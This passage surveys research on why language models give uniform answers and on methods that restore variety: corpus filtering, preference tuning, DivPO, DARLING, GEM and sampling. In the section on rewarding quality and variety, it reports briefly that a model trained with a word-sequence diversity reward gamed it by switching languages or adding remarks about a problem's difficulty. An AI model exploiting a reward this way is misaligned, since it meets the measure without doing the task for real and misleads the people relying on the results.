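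Fortier and colleagues next tested what SFT can add. They trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general instruction examples, none of which asked for a metaphor, plus 30 metaphors in the form "X is a Y". The 30 metaphors avoided the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and any image likely to influence the answers about them. They then requested 100 metaphors per topic. For most topics, one image was still clearly the most common. Time was most often a river, nostalgia a photograph, doubt a shadow and language a map, while the answers for hope were more varied. On average, the most common image appeared in 39% of answers. The added metaphors had taught the model only a format, so its tendency to describe time as a river almost certainly came from pretraining.

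Fortier and colleagues then added one metaphor for each test topic and trained the model again. An added metaphor that used the topic's most common image raised that image to between 48% and 92% of answers, while one that used the sixth most common image raised it to only 1% to 12%. The model did not pick up implausible food images at all, such as time as a sandwich or hope as ice cream, even though training repeated each example 14 times. A river still appeared in 48% of the metaphors about time.

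The model did learn to answer "sandwich" when the training set contained five to seven copies of the sandwich example. SFT can therefore introduce a new answer, but one example isn't enough. Five copies are also a sizeable share of a set of about a thousand examples, and developers' own sets can contain millions. Learning this one answer also doesn't show that the model has learned to vary its answers.

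Fortier and colleagues prompted three base models. Given only the start of a sentence introducing a metaphor about time, the models produced varied images, from a rubber band to a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front, the answers converged. Llama 3.1 called time a river in 87% of cases, OLMo 3 called it a thief in 85%, and Qwen3 called it a thief in 76%. Placing three famous metaphors before the request also produced strong convergence. With three less conventional metaphors, the river fell to 27% of answers, and 71% used images other than the river or the thief.

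These results support both sides of the dispute. As Fortier and colleagues say, the models had favourite answers before post-training. But the same base models also produced a broad range of alternatives when nothing in the prompt suggested an assistant. Plausibly, pretraining largely determines which answer will be the favourite, while post-training makes the model always respond as an assistant, the role in which the favourite dominates.

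Studies that compare training stages can measure how much variety each stage removes, but they can't explain why models converge on the river rather than the candle. Experiments with added examples can show what causes a particular image to spread, though they cover only five metaphor topics and one base model. The base models also weren't trained purely on human writing. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 may converge so readily because its pretraining data contained more assistant-style text, so some of the apparent effect of pretraining could have come from earlier chatbots.

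### What more examples of a rare answer would do

Adding more examples of rare answers to the training corpus may not make outputs more diverse. Fortier and colleagues report that an image's frequency in the corpus does not by itself predict convergence, though their analysis was preliminary and they leave a direct study of pretraining corpora to future work. Even if the base model reproduced the corpus frequencies perfectly, later training stages could cancel the gain.

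In the invented example of metaphors about time, the candle began with 5% of the corpus and disappeared after tuning and top-p sampling. If a developer doubled that share to 10% and the others shrank in proportion, the candle would have 3.3% after tuning. The river, thief and weaver would still total more than 90%, so top-p sampling would exclude the candle and no user would see it.

If the developer triples the share to 15%, the candle reaches 8% after tuning and sampling no longer removes it. But the river, thief and candle now total 90.7%, so sampling removes the weaver instead. Users still get only three metaphors, and the river still has 71% of the model's probability before sampling removes any options. To keep all five, the developer would have to change the tuning or the sampling. A wider corpus is still necessary for answers that the current one lacks.

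### Sources, filters and weights

The choice of sources limits how diverse a training corpus can be. Encyclopaedias, textbooks and news provide many facts but a narrow range of voices, while forums, transcripts, fiction and local newspapers add ways of speaking and arguing that those sources lack. Filters then remove some of that added material, often unintentionally.

Developers building an English corpus often run a program that estimates how likely each page is to be in English, then discard pages that score below a threshold. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) warns that this can remove text in non-standard and minority varieties of English. Quality classifiers trained to recognise text that resembles Wikipedia can do the same, since a page can score lower because of its dialect rather than its content.

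In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use. A classifier identified it in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered corpus, but in only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu, which keeps highly educational pages. That is a 200-fold difference, although the two corpora also differ in ways other than filtering.

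The corpus C4 allows a closer comparison because it exists both with and without a blocklist that removes any page containing certain words. Deas and colleagues report that the blocklist removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those in African American Language. It also changed which grammatical features were most common in the remaining documents. They also tested 16 automated filters, and most were more likely to keep mainstream White English than African American Language.

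The number of documents in a corpus doesn't show how well it represents a way of speaking. Three native speakers checked a sample of the C4 documents and found features of African American Language in fewer than half of them. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Some of the genuine examples were song lyrics, and some texts resembling the variety came from companies' social media accounts. More than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 may be unsuitable for a model to imitate, partly because they reinforce stereotypes. Removing the filters alone would therefore bring back a good deal of caricature and little everyday conversation.

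Strict filtering also has advantages. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) compared German-language models trained for several passes over small, high-quality selections with models trained for one pass over larger, less filtered collections. The small selections gave better results at every model size tested. But a model can do well on such tests while writing in only one register. A developer who wants both performance and variety could judge quality separately within each dialect or genre, so that forum posts are compared with other forum posts rather than with encyclopaedia entries. Speakers of a dialect could also read a sample of the rejected pages to check whether the filter is removing spam or genuine writing in that dialect.

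Deduplication can both increase and reduce variety. If a speech appears on ten thousand websites, removing the extra copies stops it from dominating the corpus and leaves more room for other text. But programs that remove near-duplicates may also delete retellings of a folk tale or local versions of a recipe, where the small differences matter. A cautious rule would delete exact copies everywhere but keep more near-copies in genres like these.

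Reweighting leaves the documents alone and changes how often training draws on each source. In one common rule, a source that makes up a share pᵢ of the corpus gets the weight

wᵢ = pᵢ^α / Σ pⱼ^α

where α = 1 keeps the original shares and α = 0 treats all sources equally. With α = 0.5, a dialect that makes up 5% of a corpus rises to about 19% of training, and the remaining 95% falls to 81%. Each dialect document then appears more than four times as often as each mainstream one. If the source is small, the model may start to memorise those documents, and no amount of repetition will supply the views or situations they leave out. New material from more writers is better when a developer can get it.

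Covering more languages adds another kind of variety, if the system uses it. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes sampling answers from Qwen3-8B using a mix of languages. Removing one language lowered the diversity score by only 2.7% on average, but the score fell faster as more were removed, which suggests that each language contributed something the others lacked. The gain came from sampling in many languages, so someone using the same model in one language would not get it automatically.

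### The experiment that is mostly missing

A direct test of coverage would train two models from the same starting point on corpora of equal size that differ in one respect, such as the share of dialect text. It would then give both models the same post-training and compare the variety of their acceptable answers before and after that step. Few published experiments resemble this design. Karouzos and colleagues leave direct tests of data composition to future work, and Fortier and colleagues say they did not test broad changes to the post-training data.

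Researchers have run controlled experiments on data diversity, but mostly to see whether it makes models more capable. *Facts in Stats* (2025) retrained small models on datasets that differed only in diversity and measured how well the models generalised to unfamiliar cases. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compared practice problems that two models, Qwen3 and SmolLM2, wrote as training text. Qwen3 always included a complete problem and solution, while SmolLM2 completed only 68% of its solutions, yet the model trained on SmolLM2's text performed better. The paper's explanation is that Qwen3's examples were too uniform for a model to keep learning anything new from them. This is a good reason to vary training data, but neither experiment measured whether the resulting models gave users more varied answers.

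Some researchers recommend changing the training corpus because they have ruled out another cause of uniform outputs. Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models write 30-word stories about Black and White men and women. In five of the six, stories about Black people were more alike than stories about White people, and in five, stories about women were more alike than stories about men. The models were about equally uncertain of the next token for every group, which would explain why raising the randomness had failed to remove the bias in earlier attempts. Lee and Jeon recommend changing the composition of the corpus and how models represent groups internally. Their evidence weakens the case for adjusting randomness, but they didn't test whether a different corpus would help.

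### When the default favours one culture

Autocomplete shows why wider coverage alone may not help the people it is meant to represent. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) describes an experiment with 60 people from India and 58 from the United States. Each participant wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4o, which they could accept with one key or ignore.

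Agarwal and colleagues found that Indian participants wrote more like the Americans when they used the tool's suggestions. The suggestions changed what they wrote about, such as which foods they named, and also how they wrote. They described their own food and festivals from a Western point of view. This reduced the variation between users from the two countries.

The study compared writing with and without AI and didn't vary the corpus, so it can't show how much of the shift came from missing data. GPT-4o can write about Diwali or Shah Rukh Khan when a user asks. Even a perfectly representative corpus could produce the same shift. Suppose that after a certain opening, 60% of the writers in the corpus continue with an American reference and 40% with an Indian one. A tool that offers only the most likely continuation would suggest the American one to everyone. A chatbot user could ask for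 something else, but as Agarwal and colleagues point out, autocomplete built into an email program gives people no way to instruct the model.

Users can reject or rewrite the suggestions, but that takes time. The Indian participants spent longer editing them to suit their own context, according to eWeek's *AI Writing Assistants Guilty of 'Cultural Stereotyping and Language Homogenization'*. The tool sped up both groups' writing, but the Americans gained more.

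## Changing post-training so that it keeps rare answers

Preference tuning can narrow a model's answers even when raters consider several of them equally good, because of what the training maximises. To keep rare answers, developers can change the penalty, the examples or the reward, or they can intervene earlier, during supervised fine-tuning.

### Why tuning favours the likeliest answer

In RLHF, the model earns a reward for each answer and pays a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before the tuning. For one request with possible answers y, training maximises

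Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where π(y) is the tuned model's probability of giving an answer, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, r(y) is the reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

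π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

DPO has the same optimum in theory. At that optimum, answers with exactly equal rewards keep the proportions they had in the reference model, so the penalty alone doesn't make a model drop one of them.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, show what happens when raters also like familiar text. They split the reward into two parts:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

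Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and α is the strength of the typicality bias. The reference model's log-probability stands in for familiarity, because a model trained on a vast amount of text gives typical wording a high probability. Putting this reward into the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y) / β)

Any positive α makes the power greater than 1. Suppose three answers are equally good and have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If α equals β, the power is 2. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. The same squaring nearly eliminated the candle in the invented example of metaphors about time. Halving β raises the power to 3, and the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05.

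To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same request and had the same correctness rating, then used two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, to compute how likely each answer was. Raters tended to find the likelier answer more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with a margin of 0.07, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

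However, the likelier of two equally correct answers may also have been clearer or better organised, in which case raters were right to prefer it. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole answer, so dividing 0.57 by a typical β doesn't give the power for a real model, and the size of the effect is less well established than its direction.

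Collecting more ratings would not help, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias. The derivation also covers only preference tuning, and Karouzos and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning had already removed most of the variety in the Think version of OLMo 3. Zhang, Yu and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes the prompt rather than the training.

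### Changing the penalty

Preference tuning can also suppress minority tastes when raters have no typicality bias. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, consider two answers that the reference model finds equally likely, when 80% of raters prefer the first. The standard reward model turns that split into a reward difference of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, at the high end of the usual range, the optimal model is e^(1.39/0.1), or about a million, times as likely to give the first answer as the second. A 55–45 split among raters would become 88–12 in the model's answers.

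A larger β would soften this, but it would also tie the model more closely to the reference model, which follows instructions less well. Slocum and colleagues get round this by noticing that the KL penalty does two jobs. One part (the cross-entropy) keeps the model's answers plausible to the reference model, and the other (the entropy) rewards the model for spreading its probability. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight, η, and the optimum becomes

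π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/η) × exp(r(y) / η)

When η equals β, this is ordinary preference tuning. When η is 1, the model reproduces the raters' 80–20 split, apart from the influence of the reference model. Combining this formula with the typicality term raises the reference probabilities to the power (α + β)/η, so setting η to α + β would cancel the typicality bias exactly. In the example above, the probabilities of the three answers would return to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. However, real differences in quality would then count for half as much, so poor answers would become more likely too.

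Slocum and colleagues tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct on human comparisons of chatbot answers and collected 16 responses to each of 500 requests. They compared Soft Preference Learning with DPO at raised temperatures (a sampling setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely). They measured diversity by embedding distance and by GPT-4o mini's ratings of how much the answers differed in content and in viewpoint. They measured quality by GPT-4o mini's verdicts on a general chatbot test, scores from a reward model trained on the same human comparisons, and closeness to the reference model. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off on all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure. Against a wider set of sampling methods, it was ahead on six.

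Quality still fell as η rose, but the text never became mostly nonsense, whereas DPO's did at high temperatures. In mathematics, the extra variety helped only on hard problems and only when the model had many attempts. With 128 attempts at the hardest school problems, the method beat standard DPO by 10%, but DPO did best on easy and medium ones.

Matching the raters' split exactly isn't always desirable. Raters disagreed on 37% of the comparisons in this dataset, and much of that may be random error. If so, a model that matched every split would reproduce the raters' mistakes as well as their tastes. Slocum and colleagues found that values of η between the two extremes worked best.

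### Choosing and weighting the examples

Developers can also leave the objective alone and change which answers the model compares. Standard DPO usually contrasts the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, so an unusual answer that comes a close second has no influence. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, introduce a different selection rule, called DivPO:

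1. Sample a pool of answers to a request and score each with a reward model.
2. Put answers near the top of the range of scores in one group and answers near the bottom in another.
3. Choose the most unusual answer from the top group as the preferred one.
4. Choose the most common answer from the bottom group as the rejected one.
5. Train on the pair with the ordinary DPO formula.

The developer sets the width of the groups. A width of 0% gives standard DPO, and wider groups allow rarer answers with lower scores. An answer can count as rare if the model gives it a low probability, its words are rare in the pool, or another model judges it to be different.

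In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation, in a fixed format. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers per model and measured diversity as the number of different names, cities or occupations divided by the number of valid answers. They measured quality as the average score from ArmoRM, a general-purpose reward model. In the "online" versions, the model keeps generating new answers to learn from during training.

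| Model | Diversity | Quality score | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 24.1% | 0.141 | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.2% | 0.140 | 100% |
| DPO | 20.4% | 0.142 | 99.3% |
| Online DPO | 8.5% | 0.139 | 99.99% |
| DivPO, rare words | 45.0% | 0.139 | 98.7% |
| Online DivPO, rare words | 54.1% | 0.141 | 99.8% |

The 45.6% increase in diversity reported in the abstract is the difference in percentage points between the two online methods, and the ratio is more than six to one. The gain over the original Llama is probably larger than it looks, because the share of unique answers tends to fall as the sample grows, and Llama gave fewer than half as many valid answers. The quality scores are less informative, because they barely differ between these models and a general reward model doesn't check whether an unfamiliar city exists.

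In the second test, the models listed five words that might appear in a story with a given title. With a group width of 30%, DivPO's answers had 74.6% more unique words than DPO's, and their ArmoRM score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 answers from the DPO model contained 31 different words, and "witness" appeared 11 times. DivPO's 16 answers contained 58 different words and had the same average score.

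Much of that gain disappeared in full stories. Lanchantin and colleagues had the original Llama write a paragraph from each set of keywords. At the same 30% setting, stories from DivPO's keywords had only 15% more unique words than stories from DPO's, and their quality score was about 2% lower. At 50%, the gain was 30% and the loss about 7%. These are measures of vocabulary, so we can't tell from them whether the plots differed. Because the tuned model wrote only the keywords, this is also a weak test of whether DivPO teaches a model to write varied stories.

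Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing*, weight training examples by deviation, meaning how much an answer differs from all the other answers to the same prompt. They add this weighting to DPO and a related method, odds ratio preference optimisation, so that unusual good answers have much more influence on training than good answers that resemble the others.

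Midjourney's best model, with 8 billion parameters, was about as diverse as a dataset of human-created texts, and its quality was similar to that of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The Decoder's *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range* reports a 23% gain in diversity for a 5% drop in a quality score based on Reddit. Given the prompt "Why are you shaking, my love? You're king now", GPT-4o mostly wrote about nervous new rulers, while the modified Llama 3.1 8B wrote about bear princes and set some of its stories underwater. Human evaluation supported the automatic results, and the comparison with human texts makes this stronger evidence than most.

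Many diversity scores favour short texts, so selecting for diversity without controlling for length may teach the model to write less. *Diverse, not Short* controls for length when choosing the training pairs. With only 3,000 pairs, it increased the variety of wording and meaning in Llama 3.1 8B and two OLMo 2 models, while quality on four creative tasks either fell slightly or rose. *Creative Preference Optimization* includes novelty, surprise and diversity in the training objective, and uses a dataset of more than 200,000 human responses and ratings from over 30 psychological tests of creativity. Its models beat GPT-4o in automated and human evaluations.

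### Rewarding quality and variety together

Reinforcement learning can reward variety directly, because the model generates a group of answers to each request and the developer can compare them. A popular method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), raises the probability of answers that score above their group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) modifies GRPO in a method called DARLING, which uses a classifier to identify answers that mean the same thing, then multiplies each answer's quality score by the share of the other answers in the group that differ from it.

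In a hypothetical example, a model writes four jokes. Two are the same good pun, the third is a different, slightly weaker joke, and the fourth is gibberish.

| Answer | Quality | Share of others that differ | Combined reward | Above or below average: quality only | Above or below average: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pun | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.225 | +0.075 |
| Same pun | 0.9 | 2/3 | 0.6 | +0.225 | +0.075 |
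| Different joke | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | +0.125 | +0.275 |
| Gibberish | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.575 | −0.425 |

Training pushes the model towards the pun if the reward measures only quality. The combined reward pushes it most towards the different joke. The gibberish gains little from being unique, because multiplying the scores keeps its reward low.

Li, Zhang and colleagues trained two Llama models on 10,000 requests from real chatbot users. They measured quality on AlpacaEval, a test of general requests in which GPT-4o compared answers, using scores corrected for length. They measured variety by counting the distinct answers in ten attempts on NoveltyBench.

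| Training | 8B: win rate | 8B: distinct answers | 70B: win rate | 70B: distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.9% | 5.28 | 44.6% | 2.95 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7% | 2.08 | 73.3% | 2.31 |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely answers | 45.6% | 3.53 | 69.5% | 3.15 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 4.34 | – | – |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 5.49 | 80.4% | 4.26 |

DARLING kept the smaller model's original variety, increased the larger model's by 44%, and had the best quality scores at both sizes. DivPO preserved most of the variety in the 8B model but had a lower win rate than ordinary GRPO. DARLING's quality was probably higher because a model that keeps trying different answers finds good ones it would otherwise have missed. In competition mathematics, where software can check the final answer, DARLING also raised the accuracy of a single attempt by 3.5 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter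 Qwen model and by 1.9 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. The chance of at least one correct answer in 128 attempts rose by 7.6 and 10.2 points, respectively.

Some details make the result less clear-cut. The diversity reward's classifier was trained on the same human labels as the one in *NoveltyBench*, so the training resembled the test. On a separate set of hard prompts, the 8B DARLING model did slightly worse than the GRPO model (31.1% against 33.9%). GRPO also normally divides each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, which magnifies tiny differences, and part of the gain came from removing that step. With the step left in, the diversity reward produced 3.35 distinct answers instead of 5.49.

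One published example shows a drawback that the scores may not reflect. A user asks which shop to try first for a leather wallet, and wants one suggestion with no explanation. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING, it names Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, but each time it adds the reasoning the user asked it to leave out.

The results also depend on how the reward measures difference. When Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of unusual four-word sequences, the 8B model gave 3.59 distinct answers at similar quality. In mathematics, the model exploited this reward by switching languages or adding remarks about the problem's difficulty. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) also rewards differences in meaning, but it uses a determinantal point process,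 which scores a set of answers by the determinant of their similarity matrix. For two answers with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

Better measures of meaning may still miss what readers notice in fiction. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that the emotional arcs and openings of stories still lose variety in a model trained with diversity-preserving methods. A model can therefore learn to vary its characters and settings while giving every story the same emotional arc.

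All these methods can reinforce an answer only if the model sometimes produces it. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) tries to widen the model's range of answers by further pretraining the base model on varied creative writing before reinforcement learning.

### What the raters get to choose from

The same limit applies to human ratings. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, raters of both kinds must pick a secular one, and the dataset won't show that their preferences differ.

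Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, each of whom chose between four answers to everyday chatbot requests. The researchers had selected three of the answers to differ in how traditional or secular they were, or in how much weight they put on security versus self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country. But when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, nearly all the models' average scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that covered only 41% of people's scores.

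Sampling four candidates independently from one model did little to fix this. On average, 15% of the sets of four included a traditional answer and 30% included a security-minded one. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues asked the model to write all four at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values", those shares rose to 60% and 53%. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

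They next tested whether models could learn more from the wider choice. Using requests from PRISM, an earlier preference dataset, they compared candidates sampled independently from one model, candidates sampled independently from 21 models, and negatively correlated candidates, which one model was prompted to write together. A judge based on GPT-4o picked the candidate that best expressed a given value, and they trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on those choices. Models fine-tuned on either set of independent candidates beat the original models only about half the time, no better than chance. Models fine-tuned on the negatively correlated candidates won about 70% to 90% of the time.

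The same judge chose the training answers and picked the winners, and a win meant only that an answer expressed the intended value more strongly. The experiment therefore shows that the models learned the preference, but not that their answers were as helpful as before. Each model also learned a single value, so moving everyone from a chatbot that gives secular answers to one that gives traditional answers would not make the answers more varied.

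Zhang, Milli and colleagues used the technique to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated the answers to each of 2,582 requests, so developers can see how opinion divides on a single question. The varied candidates help the dataset record disagreement, but if developers pool all the ratings into one reward and tune with the usual penalty, the majority's choice will still crowd out the rest, as Slocum and colleagues' formula predicts.

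### Changing supervised fine-tuning

SFT normally uses cross-entropy, an error measure that falls as the model gives more probability to the example answer. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of training on the sentence "I like coffee", which makes "coffee" more likely but also makes "tea" less likely, even though "tea" would have been a good answer too.

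In the GEM paper's numerical example, four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third is correct. Cross-entropy raises the third token's score by 0.8, lowers the others by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and continues until the others have almost no probability left. The simplest form of GEM lowers only the first token's score, because that is the wrong answer the model currently favours, and stops once the correct token is the most likely. The second and fourth tokens lose much less probability this way.

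For real training, Li, Chen and colleagues use a softer version that takes probability from every alternative, but relatively less from the rare ones. Its theoretical optimum raises the probabilities in the training data to a power below 1, the reverse of what typicality bias does. At their setting of 0.7, answers with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 would end up at about 0.45, 0.31 and 0.24. Preference tuning afterwards could widen the gaps again.

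The experiments compared GEM with cross-entropy by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers by other models. Entropy was 0.76 with GEM and 0.42 with cross-entropy, and GEM's answers shared less wording, as measured by Self-BLEU. The quality of single answers was almost the same. GEM's win rate on AlpacaEval was 24.9%, against 24.5% for cross-entropy, and 32.6% of its programs passed their tests, against 32.7%. With 100 attempts at each programming problem, GEM solved 82.5% and cross-entropy 75.5%. The average score on six tests of general ability fell by only 0.3 points during fine-tuning with GEM, compared with 1.5 with cross-entropy. These are good results for keeping a range of workable solutions, but they don't include human judgements of creative writing.

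Cross-entropy doesn't always reduce variety. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the loss of variety as a problem with fairly small datasets, where the model concentrates on the few answers it has seen. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models start out more varied than the target data, and that SFT can raise or lower diversity towards the target level. The training examples can also make a model favour particular answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) recounts how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a man named Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A developer who finds such a cluster can remove some of the examples without changing the training method.

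### Training on the whole spread of answers

If the problem with ordinary SFT is that it shows the model one answer at a time, developers could instead use distributional alignment, which shows it the full range of answers and how common each one is. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) applied this to Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a very small model, using 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. For example, when asked whether education spending should be a federal priority, 53.8% of people called it a top priority, 34.0% important but not a top priority, and 8.2% a lower priority, while 3.9% opposed it.

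Jo's training objective is cross-entropy with those percentages as the target:

−Σ P(y) ln Q(y)

where P(y) is the share of people who gave an answer and Q(y) is the model's probability of giving it. This sum is smallest when Q equals P, so the best possible model gives the top answer 53.8% of the time, with no incentive to go higher. Cross-entropy pushes a model towards certainty only when the data contains a single answer.

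Jo measured the remaining mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, which reflects how much probability would have to move along the scale of options, and how far. On questions the model had not seen, the average distance was 0.22 before training and 0.13 afterwards. Using the single best temperature for all questions reduced the average only to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11, but that requires knowing the survey results in advance.

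Open-ended questions were much harder. Jo trained the model on a tenth of 8,714 questions from the game show *Family Feud*, which asks 100 people questions such as what they read besides books. On unseen questions, the share of probability that would have to move to match people's answers (the total variation distance) fell from about 74% to 67%. The proportion of questions on which none of the model's answers matched a human one fell from about 30% to 20%. A larger model trained on more of the questions might do better.

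What the model learned from one survey topic carried over to another only when the two were related, such as politics and trust in institutions. After training on *Family Feud*, the model still gave coherent answers to other requests but lost its ability to write creatively.

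## Sampling and prompting for variety at generation time

Someone who can't retrain a model can still change how it picks each word, what text surrounds the request, or what the request asks for. Changing a sampling setting takes no extra computation, while having the model rewrite every answer after reading some of the others can nearly quadruple the number of tokens.

### Temperature and cut-offs

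Temperature, T, changes the probability p of each possible next token to

p′ ∝ p^(1/T)

Temperatures above 1 flatten the probabilities, and temperatures below 1 sharpen them. In the invented example of metaphors about time, tuning squared the base model's probabilities. Suppose the tuned model also spreads 1% of its probability evenly over 10,000 words that make no sense after "Time is a".

| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
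|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 96.6% | 76.2% | 35.0% | 7.4% |
| Thief | 2.5% | 12.2% | 10.3% | 3.0% |
| Weaver | 0.8% | 6.9% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Train | 0.2% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| Candle | 0.01% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Any senseless word | 0% | 1.0% | 42.0% | 85.1% |

At a temperature of 2, the five good words return to the base model's proportions, because taking the square root undoes the squaring. But more than five samples in six are now nonsense, because there are 10,000 senseless words, even though each is still much rarer than the candle.

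Truncation is meant to remove that tail. Besides top-p sampling, developers can use top-k, which keeps the k most probable tokens, or min-p, which keeps tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. In this example, top-k with k = 5 would work perfectly at T = 2, but only because every good word ranks above every bad one and we know there are five good ones.

Real models often fail to meet those conditions, as Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Sampling More, Getting Less*. They took the possible next tokens at a point in a story, let the model finish the text after each one, and had an AI judge mark each result as acceptable or not. Acceptable tokens appeared far down the ranking, mixed with unacceptable ones, so any cut-off either lost good continuations or admitted bad ones. Naming a US state was easier. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ranked the valid tokens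 first, and a cut-off set to the exact number of valid tokens at each step gave perfect results, but the ordinary rules, which can only approximate that number, did not.

Small losses multiply over a long text. If a cut-off discards a fifth of the acceptable continuations at each of ten points, only about 11% (0.8¹⁰) of the acceptable texts remain possible. Banayeeanzade and colleagues also prove a limit on the variety that adjusting temperature alone can achieve, in an idealised model where valid tokens rank first and probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If nearly every output must be valid, the effective number of different outputs is at most about 1/2^m of the number of valid outputs, where m is the number of points that offer a real choice. For ten such points, this is less than a thousandth.

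Larger models did only slightly better at ranking valid tokens first. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for a random city, it repeatedly named Valparaíso in Chile. They got more variety by restricting the first two steps to tokens that the judge had approved. Embedding diversity was then 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best top-k setting and 0.25 for the best top-p setting that kept at least 80% of outputs valid. However, the scores varied widely between prompts, and judging every candidate token this way would take a great deal of computation.

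Raising the temperature also tends to change wording before it changes ideas. Suppose a model is 99 times as likely to choose the river as the thief, but equally likely to write "flows" or "runs". A temperature of 1.5 reduces the first ratio to about 21 to 1, so the model still chooses the river more than 95% of the time. A text contains many near-even choices of wording but perhaps only one or two choices that settle the idea, because once the model has written "river", the rest of the text has to be about a river.

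Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, collected 20 stories for each of 100 prompts from DeepSeek-V3.2. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 lowered Self-BLEU from 0.17 to 0.07, which means that the stories shared much less wording. But an AI judge rated the stories as less different from each other (4.74 out of 10, down from 5.31) and slightly worse in quality (7.91, down from 8.21). The effect depends on the request. On *NoveltyBench*, which has many shorter requests, the number of distinct answers in 20 rose from 17.9 to 19.3. In the earlier study of book reviews and programs, Wu and colleagues found that changing the sampling or the prompt was not enough to restore the missing variety.

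### The chat template

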